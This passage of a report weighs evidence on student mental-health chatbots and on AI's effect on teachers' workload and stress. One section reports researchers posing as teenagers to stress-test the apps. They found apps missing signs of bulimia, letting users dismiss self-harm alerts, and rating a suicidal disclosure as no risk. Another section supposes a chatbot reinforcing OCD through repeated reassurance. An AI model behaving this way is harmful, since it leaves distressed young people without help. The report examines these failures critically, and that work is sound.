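| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The trial took place during a long period of national stress, and Kai may have protected students from some of its effects. That would be a real benefit, but the average Kai user's anxiety fell by less than one point.

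The table is not good evidence that a chatbot beats therapy, because this group therapy worked no better than waiting for anxiety. The therapy took place in groups of about 20, so the result is also a poor guide to how Kai compares with a counsellor who sees one student at a time. Shoshani told HCPLive, in *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, that she would not describe AI as "better than therapy". The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists a second experiment with individual university counselling, which would be more useful to a college.

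By week 12, 39% of students had stopped using Kai. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Among those who remained, Kai users were still less anxious than the others.

The registry entry describes the trial as self-funded, with course credit for the students, but Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. The researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after they began collecting data. They registered substance use as a main outcome, but neither report lists it among the measured outcomes. These points are good reasons for an independent team to repeat the trial, though they do not make the results wrong. Kuta and colleagues (2026) tested another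 AI therapy chatbot in a trial and found no significant differences between groups in depression or anxiety, though their sample may have been too small to detect them.

Dolan reports that Kai users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. Some may have felt better and no longer needed it, but others may have settled for the chatbot, which would matter if their condition later worsened.

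### From university volunteers to schoolchildren

The students in both trials had volunteered, and the Israeli trial excluded anyone who was actively suicidal, already in treatment or severely ill. A school that gives an app to every pupil would include pupils like these, so the trials are weak evidence about how safe the app would be for the pupils a school worries about most. The trials are more relevant to adult apprentices, who are closer in age to the students, although apprentices may have less free time and no campus counselling service.

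There is much less direct evidence from schools. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) followed users of the Alongside app aged 10 to 18 in Texas and New Mexico, without random assignment. According to Common Sense Media's summary, distress had fallen slightly after one month, but by three months the improvement remained only among students who began with high distress. Depression, anxiety and loneliness mostly did not change. Common Sense Media calls this the strongest independent evidence on the app, but co-author Elsa Friis is Alongside's director of product and clinical care.

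An earlier study of Kai found a larger rise in wellbeing but had no comparison group. In Vertsberger, Naor and Winsberg (2022), the average wellbeing score of 10,387 users aged 14 to 18 rose from 39 to 54 out of 100, according to *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a 2026 review that found only nine studies with health outcomes. Teenagers often start using such an app when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. In the later randomised trial, Kai users' scores on the same questionnaire rose by less than seven points.

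Even when an app helps, the AI may not be the reason. Common Sense Media describes an experiment in which people who used ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, improved more than those who used a purpose-built AI chatbot. People may benefit partly from putting their worries into words, whatever the software replies.

### Does heavy use make students lonely?

Several surveys have linked emotional use of AI with poor mental health, and Shoshani and colleagues cite research connecting strong attachment to chatbots with social isolation. Such a link can appear even if chatbots do no harm. Suppose a college has 400 students, 100 of them lonely, and a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. If 40% of the lonely students and 10% of the others use it heavily, there are 70 heavy users, 40 of whom (57%) are lonely. Among the other 330 students, 60 (18%) are lonely. A survey would find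 heavy users about three times as likely to be lonely as the other students.

In the Israeli trial, students who were lonelier at the start used Kai more. The 51 loneliest users spent about 124 minutes a week with it, and the 71 least lonely spent about 61. The researchers measured loneliness before anyone received Kai, so Kai could not have caused it. Lonelier students also had larger falls in anxiety. The published results do not include loneliness after the trial, so heavy use might still have made some students lonelier.

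Claims that heavy use is good for students have the same weakness. Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, but they may have kept writing because they already felt better. A student who found the chatbot useless would have stopped early and been counted as a light user who did not improve.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Loneliness fell on average, but people who used the chatbot for longest each day tended to have worse outcomes. Participants chose how long to chat, so the trial doesn't show whether longer use caused those outcomes.

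To find out how heavy chatbot use affects students, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random. The chatbot Alongside already closes its chat after 60 messages in three hours. A trial could give some students that limit and others a limit of 20, then measure loneliness and time spent with friends for several months. Researchers would also need to ask about other chatbots, because students who reach the limit may open ChatGPT instead.

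Dependence is a separate question from loneliness. A student might feel less lonely because of a chatbot and still be unable to get through an evening without it. In the survey that Vilcarino describes, researchers classed 9% of young people as "emotionally entangled superusers", meaning they were emotionally vulnerable and turned to AI for connection. This classification does not show whether they were vulnerable before they started using AI.

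### What happened when researchers posed as teenagers

For Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment, five researchers exchanged more than 3,100 messages with five mental health apps, using test accounts for children aged 8 to 15. They posed as students with 13 kinds of difficulty, from anxiety to psychosis, and psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. Common Sense Media rated the risk as minimal for Sonar, low for Alongside and unacceptable for Wysa's consumer app. The other two apps disappeared from app stores during the assessment, without warning to users.

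The consumer apps failed most consistently at connecting hints spread over a conversation. One tester mentioned vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, which together suggest bulimia. Wysa offered breathing exercises and did not start its crisis procedure until the tester named a laxative. After a message about suicide or self-harm, a user could choose "You misunderstood", and the app would change the subject.

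Wysa's chief executive told Prothero that the researchers had tested a free self-help tool for adults, not the company's product for young people. She rejected the description of the tool as unsafe. The distinction matters to a school, which would buy the youth product. It is less convincing as a defence of the free app, because Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13.

A chatbot's replies can do harm even when they sound kind. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask for reassurance repeatedly, and treatment teaches them to manage without it. A chatbot that reassures a student with the disorder thirty times in one night reinforces the disorder, but a teacher who read only one of those replies would probably approve it.

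The school products made mistakes too. One of them, Alongside, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None" and had trouble recognising eating disorders. The company told Prothero that it had since improved how it handles them. In an earlier assessment of general chatbots, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently missed signs of mental illness in teenagers. Those models are now a year old, so their successors may not make the same errors.

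The tests used invented students, so they show what an app can get wrong but not how often real teenagers come to harm. The institute behind them takes money from industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, though it says companies have no influence over the results.

### Who sees a disclosure, and how soon

In this setting, human oversight mostly means that someone learns when a student is in danger and can act. The arrangements differ greatly between products. The trial reports and Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describe those for Kai.

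| Product | Who sees a disclosure | How soon | Their training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | The coach in the conversation, then the school and usually a parent | Within 15 minutes in tests | A relevant degree and 40 to 60 hours' preparation |
| Alongside | School staff and a parent, after an alert | Within 15 minutes in tests | Clinicians review flagged chats, and counsellors follow up |
| Kai, in the trial | Clinicians, after an alert | A team is on call day and night | Licensed |
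| Chatbot on a student's own phone | Nobody at school | When the student tells someone | None |

The 15-minute result is impressive, but it comes from a handful of staged crises. The 15 minutes also run from a disclosure that the system or a coach recognised. When Alongside rated a suicidal message as no risk, a counsellor looking at the dashboard might never have opened it.

Sonar avoids that problem by having a person in every conversation. Students text a coach, and the AI suggests replies that the coach can send or change. Coaches have about 15 active conversations on average, and 30 or more in a busy hour. With 30 conversations, a coach has two minutes an hour for each student. Not every conversation needs attention at once, but a busy coach has a reason to accept suggested replies without much thought. Common Sense Media warns of this risk. Sonar could measure how often it happens by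 putting poor suggestions in practice conversations.

Like the Eedi trial, the Kai trial had no group that used the AI without human oversight, so a college that bought only the chatbot would be using it in a way the researchers did not test. The same caution applies to Therabot, a chatbot that greatly reduced adults' symptoms compared with a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the view of the trial's first author that no such system is ready to work on its own.

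### What a student loses without privacy

Students confide in chatbots partly because nobody they know is listening. In the Israeli trial, many said they found it easier to open up to software, without fear of judgement. Students lose that advantage if their school reads all their conversations with the chatbot.

As a compromise, Alongside keeps conversations confidential unless a student seems to be at risk. If one does, it asks them a set of structured questions and sends the counsellor the answers, but not the earlier chat. It tells the student what it will share and lets them add a message, which gives them some control when they may feel they have none. However, the counsellor loses context and may have to ask a distressed student to explain everything again.

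A call home can also be dangerous if the student is upset because of a parent, or has told the app that they are gay and their family does not know. Some US states require school staff to inform parents if a student discloses their sexual or gender identity to a counsellor. Common Sense Media suggests that school apps in those states should probably avoid the subject for now. That would prevent an app from outing a student, but it would also withhold support on the subject from young people who are among the most likely to consider suicide.

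This is a good reason to have a person decide whom to contact. Sonar's staff can judge that a parent is the wrong person to call, whereas an automatic message goes to whichever number is on file.

### Should schools provide these tools?

The case for providing them is that many students already ask general chatbots for help, often at night. 77% of Sonar's users write late in the evening or early in the morning, when a school with too few counsellors cannot offer support. If a student is going to tell a chatbot "I can't do this any more" at 2 am, it is better that a trained adult finds out.

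That argument assumes that students would use the school's tool instead of their own chatbot. No published study appears to have tested this. Students with the most to hide may be the least willing to use an app provided by the school. The school could then end up supervising conversations about mild exam stress while students continue to discuss serious problems elsewhere.

Opponents can also point out that little is known about the benefits for children. A school's recommendation may lead students and parents to trust an app more than the evidence justifies, and a student who believes they are already getting help may not look for more. Because an app costs less than a counsellor, a school under financial pressure could buy one and leave a counsellor's post empty, with nobody to respond to the alerts. Nevada has partly addressed this risk by barring public schools from using AI to do counsellors'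 work. In England, an app built for talking about feelings may be hard to reconcile with official standards that discourage emotional dependence on AI.

At present, the case is stronger for a narrow tool in a school that already has people to respond. Its main value would be getting students to a counsellor sooner, which is useful even if the chatbot itself does nothing for anxiety. Schools without enough counsellors need help most, but they have the weakest case for buying such an app unless the supplier provides its own trained staff, as Sonar does.

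Common Sense Media advises schools to judge a product by what happens when a student discloses a crisis, and to ask for proof that the supplier has tested its procedure. The safeguarding lead could send a worrying test message from a fictional student on a Sunday night, with the usual warning to colleagues, and time how long a person takes to respond. The contract should also require notice before the service closes, so that students who rely on it do not lose it without warning.

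## Staff wellbeing, workload and the cost of checking

Much of the case for using AI is that it saves staff time, but checking its output also takes time. In trials, AI has saved teachers time on lesson planning, though much less than some surveys suggest. There is less evidence on whether it still saves time when staff check its output carefully, and very little on whether staff feel better as a result.

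### Trials of AI for lesson planning

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds education research in England, has paid for two trials. The first, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024), involved 259 science teachers in 68 schools and lasted ten weeks. The researchers randomly assigned schools either to use ChatGPT when preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13 or to use no generative AI for those lessons. Teachers recorded their time in weekly diaries (Poet and Aston, *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*).

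In the second half of the trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes the other teachers spent. A panel of experts who did not know which group had made the resources found no evidence of a difference in quality.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. According to NFER, the research organisation that ran the trial, the teachers used ChatGPT 3.5, the free model in summer 2024. Current models are far more capable. It would also be hard to recruit a comparison group without AI now, because about four in five UK teachers use it.

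The second trial tested Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson assistant, with 464 primary teachers in autumn 2025. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, compared with about 3.3 hours for the others, a saving of 49 minutes (24%). Teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool, so the saving over planning without AI could be larger.

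The time saving is larger than teachers' use of Aila seems to explain. They used it for only about 7% of lessons, so if all lessons took equally long to prepare, eliminating preparation for those lessons would have saved only 7%. Teachers found Aila most useful for unfamiliar topics, which take longer to prepare, but the lessons they used it for would have to take more than three times as long as average to explain the whole saving. Some teachers may have reused Aila's material in other lessons. Others, knowing that they were testing a time-saving tool, may have planned faster in general or recorded fewer minutes. The EEF gives the trial its "high" security rating for its rigorous design, but teachers inevitably knew which group they were in.

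In both trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went on. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, the foundation's chief executive, Becky Francis, said AI was far from a "silver bullet" for workload.

Studies elsewhere report far bigger savings, but the teachers in them had different planning workloads to begin with. *ConnectED* (2026) describes a Vietnamese system that cut the preparation of a 45-minute lesson from three or four hours to 15 or 20 minutes, most of which teachers spent reviewing and approving the output. Teachers in the Aila trial's comparison group spent about as long on a whole week's lessons as the Vietnamese teachers had spent on one lesson before using the system. In *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), teachers in low-resource schools reported less stress and stopped writing out lesson plans by hand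 in an official format, because the AI's plans met the requirement with few edits. A school system could save much of that time without AI by dropping the requirement.

### Why teachers' own estimates are higher

The best-known estimate of the time AI saves teachers is much larger than the saving found in either English trial. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 US public school teachers, found that those who used AI at least weekly saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. Gallup calculated that this adds up to about six working weeks over a school year.

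Other estimates of the time saved vary widely. When Oak launched Aila, it said research with around 60 teachers had found a saving of about three and a half hours a week (Booth, *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*). Kenney reports that regular AI users in the June 2026 YouGov poll of UK teachers tended to put their saving at one or two hours.

| Source | Whose time | Saving per week | Method |
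|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Science teachers assigned to use ChatGPT | 25 minutes, for some of their classes | Diaries from two randomly assigned groups |
| The Aila trial | Primary teachers assigned to use Aila | 49 minutes | Diaries from two randomly assigned groups |
| YouGov poll | Teachers who use AI daily or weekly | Usually one or two hours | Teachers' estimates |
| Oak's early research | About 60 teachers | About 3.5 hours | Qualitative research |
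| Gallup | Teachers who use AI at least weekly | 5.9 hours | Teachers' estimates for six tasks, added together |

Gallup's figure of 5.9 hours covers only the most committed users, who made up 32% of teachers. If nobody else saved any time, the average across all teachers would be about 1.9 hours (0.32 × 5.9). The trials' averages include everyone who was supposed to use the tool, including the 19% of the Aila group who never did. Gallup also counted time saved on marking, administration and data analysis, whereas the trials counted only preparation.

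Memory and rounding could also have raised Gallup's total. Teachers had to imagine how long each task would have taken without AI and give the saving to the nearest half hour. A teacher who saved 15 minutes on each of six tasks, or an hour and a half in total, could round each answer up and report three hours. Gallup did subtract time when teachers said AI slowed them down, and it trimmed extreme answers.

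The trials' diaries were also self-reports, but both groups kept them, so errors common to both largely cancel out in the comparison. Schools can expect AI to save closer to one hour of planning time a week than six. For marking, reports and emails, the evidence is mostly estimates.

### A time budget for one set of feedback

Feedback may save less time than planning, because the teacher has to check a separate draft for every student. Suppose a teacher gives written comments on 30 essays. The figures in this example are invented for illustration:

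- reading an essay takes 4 minutes
- writing a comment by hand takes 3 minutes
- checking an AI draft against an essay the teacher has just read takes 1 minute
- a quarter of the drafts need an edit, which takes 2 minutes
- uploading the essays and writing the prompt takes 10 minutes in all

By hand, the set takes 30 × (4 + 3) = 210 minutes. With AI drafts, the teacher still has to read every essay, because otherwise there is no way of knowing whether a comment is true. The saving therefore comes only from the writing:

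saving = essays × (writing − checking − share edited × editing) − set-up

= 30 × (3 − 1 − 0.25 × 2) − 10 = 35 minutes

| How the teacher works | Total time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Writes every comment by hand | 210 minutes | None |
| Reads each essay and spends 1 minute checking the draft | 175 minutes | 35 minutes |
| The same, but half the drafts need an edit | 190 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reads each essay and spends 2 minutes 10 seconds checking the draft | 210 minutes | None |
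| Checks each draft for 1 minute without reading the essay | 55 minutes | 155 minutes |

Proper checking cancels out the time saved once it takes 2 minutes 10 seconds per draft comment. A teacher reading 240 words a minute needs about 12 seconds to read a 50-word comment and 75 seconds to read a 300-word one, before comparing either with the essay. Asking the tool for short comments is an easy way to save time and still check them properly.

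In the last row, the teacher who doesn't read the essays saves two more hours than the one who does, and the comments may look just as good, so it is tempting to skip the reading. If a school says AI has cut the time for marking a set by three-quarters, its leaders should ask whether anyone is still reading the essays.

AI is more likely to save time on worksheets, because one check serves the whole class. If a worksheet takes 40 minutes to write and 5 to generate, the teacher saves time as long as checking takes less than 35 minutes. This may be why the clearest evidence of time savings comes from planning.

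AI drafts also help more when staff have to read the work for another reason. In the trial in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, a browser extension showed the 11 teaching assistants a draft only after they had graded a student's work, so they had already read it. The trial tested whether this changed how much optional feedback they gave. An assistant who uses the time saved to write more comments does better work but still works the same hours.

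### What fills the time that AI saves

Most teachers who use AI do not work shorter hours. In the YouGov poll, 51% of them said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours, while 55% said they worked the same and 4% said they worked more. Duncan Verry of Bett, which commissioned the poll, said in Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, "The time comes back and something else fills it." Under-35s were more likely than over-55s to say they worked fewer hours, by 41% to 26%.

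How teachers use the time they save affects their wellbeing. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically used it for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload. *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026) reports a Gallup survey, released in October 2026, in which 64% of US teachers who use AI said it freed up time for the work they value most, such as helping students, and 7% said they lost time. In the same survey, 85% of educators said that helping a student through something difficult makes them feel they matter a great deal, and 9% said this of paperwork. Teachers who spend less time on paperwork and more with students may therefore be happier in the job, even if they work the same hours.

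Stomp's *How do we know AI is making a difference for teachers*, a commentary on Singapore's schools, warns that if AI tools are unreliable, teachers will save time on one task only to spend it verifying another.

When AI saves time, managers can raise their expectations. Once they know that a differentiated worksheet takes five minutes to generate, they may expect three versions of every worksheet, and someone has to check each one. There is no good measurement of how often this happens in schools. The nearest evidence comes from business, where heise online's *Study* describes eight months of fieldwork at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Staff using AI worked faster and sometimes chose to work longer, and the researchers warned of fatigue, poorer decisions and burnout. Teachers may respond differently because they have fixed timetables, but their planning and marking can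 also spread into evenings.

In Gallup's *Unclear and Unrealistic Expectations Threaten Teacher Retention and Wellbeing* (2026), 77% of US teachers who faced unrealistic expectations were frequently burned out, compared with 21% of those who called their expectations extremely realistic. This doesn't prove that expectations cause burnout, because exhausted teachers may find any target unrealistic. It is still a reason for schools to agree what staff will stop doing before introducing a time-saving tool.

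Unions have an interest in who gets that time. The school leaders' union ASCL welcomed Aila at its launch, and its general secretary, Pepe Di'Iasio, hoped it would give teachers "their Sunday nights back". The trial's 49 minutes would cover part of a Sunday evening, if no other work filled them. ASCL's members decide what else to ask of staff, so its welcome is a poor guide to what unions of classroom teachers want.

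### What surveys and interviews show about stress

Only weak evidence connects AI with teachers' stress. Marshall and Pressley (2026), in *We Studied How AI Shapes Teachers’ Well-Being. Here’s What We Found*, surveyed more than 400 US teachers about their confidence with AI, workload, anxiety and mental wellbeing. They found no direct link between AI and a lighter workload. Instead, a statistical model fitted a chain of associations:

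1. Teachers who were confident about using AI in lessons also felt better able to engage students.
2. Those who felt able to engage students perceived their workload as lighter.
3. Those with a lighter perceived workload were less anxious.
4. Less anxious teachers had better wellbeing.

The order of the chain comes from the researchers' theory. They asked about everything at one point in time, so the data fit other explanations too. For example, a calm teacher with a well-behaved class may have the energy to learn a new tool, and would then appear in the survey as a confident AI user with low anxiety. Marshall and Pressley say they are not claiming that AI will improve mental health.

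In interviews for *Relief or displacement?* (2025), one US high school teacher described turning to AI to lighten the mental load that often led to burnout. Another said that teachers are isolated even though they are always with people, and that AI helped with ideas when they were exhausted. For that teacher, AI was partly a substitute for a colleague. This may be welcome late in the evening, but a school might do more good by giving its staff time to plan together.

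National figures show no obvious effect of AI on teachers' stress. In England, 86% of teachers and leaders said in 2025 that they experienced stress at work, down from 89% a year earlier, according to Schools Week's *6 encouraging findings from DfE’s workload survey*. In the United States, burnout among teachers rose from 54% in 2021 to 57% in 2026, according to a RAND survey reported by K-12 Dive. AI use grew quickly in both countries, but many other things affect teachers' stress, so both trends are weak evidence about AI.

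### What trials have yet to measure

Neither EEF trial reports an effect on stress or burnout. The 49 minutes saved in the Aila trial may have given teachers some relief, since almost all of them called lesson planning a source of stress and felt they spent too long on it. But fewer than one in five felt that Aila had meaningfully influenced their planning or teaching. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, told K-12 Dive that it is still unknown whether AI reduces burnout.

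Two registered trials could fill part of the gap. *Gen AI Platform for Teachers* gives all its teachers an AI platform and some of them extra guidance, then looks at how they divide their time between tasks. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* randomly assigns teachers in Greece to parts of an eight-week course, including instruction on AI oversight. The Greek trial could show whether training in checking makes teachers faster, or slower because they check more. Both registrations focus on how teachers work, so trials of this kind could cheaply and usefully add a burnout questionnaire before and after.

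### Autonomy and the sense of being good at the job

Teachers seem to like AI most when they can choose how to use it. In the Aila trial, some teachers valued using the tool as much or as little as they wanted, and the EEF concluded that planning tools are most useful when teachers have this choice. Several teachers in *Relief or displacement?* took up AI because it gave them creative ideas for their own lessons. A school that made everyone plan with the same tool could lose these benefits, even if it still saved teachers time.

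Staff can also learn from supervising AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on the LearnLM trial, in which tutors approved each message an AI tutor drafted. Three of the five tutors interviewed said the work had developed their own practice. One began asking students why they had chosen an answer, instead of trying to identify the misconception herself as she had before. Another compared reading the drafts to watching another teacher. Across all 17 tutors, average self-rated comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 over the trial.

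Those five tutors each had at least six years' teaching experience, so they could recognise a good question. They also had to judge every draft before sending it, which may be why they learned from the drafts. A new teacher who downloads a finished lesson gets much less practice in deciding what to ask a class.

Alp Sungu thinks that many teachers in the Turkish trial used their AI assistant as a "material generating machine" for homework and lecture notes, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. The EEF asks schools to consider how handing the whole task of planning to AI might affect professional expertise. The Aila trial gives this concern some weight, because the newest teachers benefited most and also have the most to learn about planning. But a ten-week trial is too short to show whether anyone's skills decline. To find out, researchers could ask teachers to plan a lesson without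 AI after a year of using it, and compare their plans with those of teachers who had used it less.

### Answering for work that a machine wrote

Teachers largely accept that checking AI output is their job. All 18 people interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), most of them teachers, treated review by a teacher as a condition of using AI. They may have been thinking of work that is easy to check, such as a quiz, but in the YouGov poll, 13% of UK teachers who use AI used it for contributions to documents about special educational needs. An error in one of those documents could affect the support a child gets, and the teacher is professionally responsible for that error.

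No study appears to have measured how stressful this responsibility is. The closest figure comes from a 2025 YouGov poll, reported in Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*, in which 44% of teachers using AI felt they were "not doing their job properly". They may have felt guilty about taking a shortcut, worried about unchecked errors, or feared what colleagues would think. Each of these would need a different response. More time for checking would help a teacher who worries about errors, but not one who thinks teachers should write their own worksheets.

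Clear rules might ease guilt and fear of disapproval. Marshall and Pressley say unclear guidance can make teachers anxious, and many UK teachers have little guidance. In the 2026 poll, 48% said their school had no written AI policy. Only 18% of those whose school had one said they understood it well. A headteacher could reassure staff by publishing a short list of acceptable uses of AI, with a realistic estimate of how long each check should take.

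### The work of dealing with suspected cheating

Teachers also now spend time dealing with suspected AI use in pupils' work, which cancels some of the time AI saves them. In the four weeks before the 2026 poll, 57% of secondary teachers had suspected at least one pupil of using AI without permission in work they handed in. Over a year, 76% of secondary teachers who mark work had graded something they suspected was AI-generated.

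Every suspicion takes time to investigate, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a teacher spends 15 minutes comparing an essay with the pupil's earlier work, 15 talking to the pupil and 10 writing notes. That case takes 40 minutes, more than the science teachers in the ChatGPT trial saved in a week. The investigation may also damage the teacher's relationship with a pupil who did nothing wrong.

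Teachers disagree about what to do. In the same poll, 30% would keep extended-writing coursework but add better detection software, 29% would replace it with supervised writing in class, and only 4% would leave it as it is. Teachers would still have to investigate each flag from detection software. Supervised writing would remove most of that work but take up lesson time.

Redesigning a course takes even more work. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) studied instructors who were changing their courses because students had started using AI. In its survey, 53% said they did not have enough resources, such as funding and training. Some interviewees had spent their own money on AI tools for students. Others reached their goals with free tools and small changes, so a complete redesign is not always necessary.

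### AI used to recruit or assess staff

AI output can also be about staff. So far the examples from schools are mostly administrative. *District HR leaders* (Merod, 2026) reports that Fairfax County Public Schools in Virginia used AI to write a program that sorted the records of more than 40,000 employees. The district's head of human resources said this freed his team for more strategic work. Leaders in the field urged districts to keep people in charge of decisions.

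Recruitment would be a riskier use. If software rejects a good applicant for a teaching post, nobody at the school will meet that applicant, so nobody will notice the error. The EU AI Act lists recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk uses, alongside those in education. A headteacher who reads only the software's shortlist would not be meaningfully involved in rejecting everyone else, by the standard that the UK's data protection regulator sets for recruitment.

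AI can already analyse lessons, and one such system advised online instructors in a trial by Demszky and colleagues. Employers could use the same analysis to score teachers in appraisals, and teachers would then have good reason to teach in ways the software scores highly.

A marking tool can log how long each teacher spends on an AI draft and how many drafts they change. If managers used those figures to judge staff, a teacher could improve their record by leaving drafts open and making needless edits, without catching more errors. A school should therefore tell staff what its tools record, and use the logs to find faults in the AI and the checking process rather than to rank people.

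### Colleges and training providers

Nearly all the measurements of time and stress come from schoolteachers. The Research Schools Network's *Can AI save us time and reduce workload* notes that Ofsted's study of early adopters concluded that AI can save teachers time. The Ofsted study included further education colleges, but it did not measure anyone's hours.

A trial in colleges will start in February 2027. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes plans to randomly assign subject departments, from GCSE resits to construction, to receive short guidance on Microsoft's AI assistant or continue as usual. Teachers will keep weekly diaries until May, and about half will share lesson materials so that researchers can judge their quality. Because both groups may use AI, the trial will test whether the guidance saves time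 rather than whether AI itself does. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guidance and will also evaluate it, so it is especially important to publish the analysis plan in advance.

Only general further education colleges and sixth form colleges can take part, which leaves out independent training providers. Assessors at these providers have different demands on their time from a teacher marking essays. Suppose an assessor spends 30 minutes watching an apprentice and normally needs 20 minutes to write it up. If AI drafts the write-up and she checks it from memory that afternoon in 5 minutes, she saves 15 minutes. If she leaves it until the end of the month and has to replay the whole recording, checking takes longer than writing it herself. For these staff, protecting ten minutes after each visit may do more for their workload and the quality of their checking than a better AI model would.
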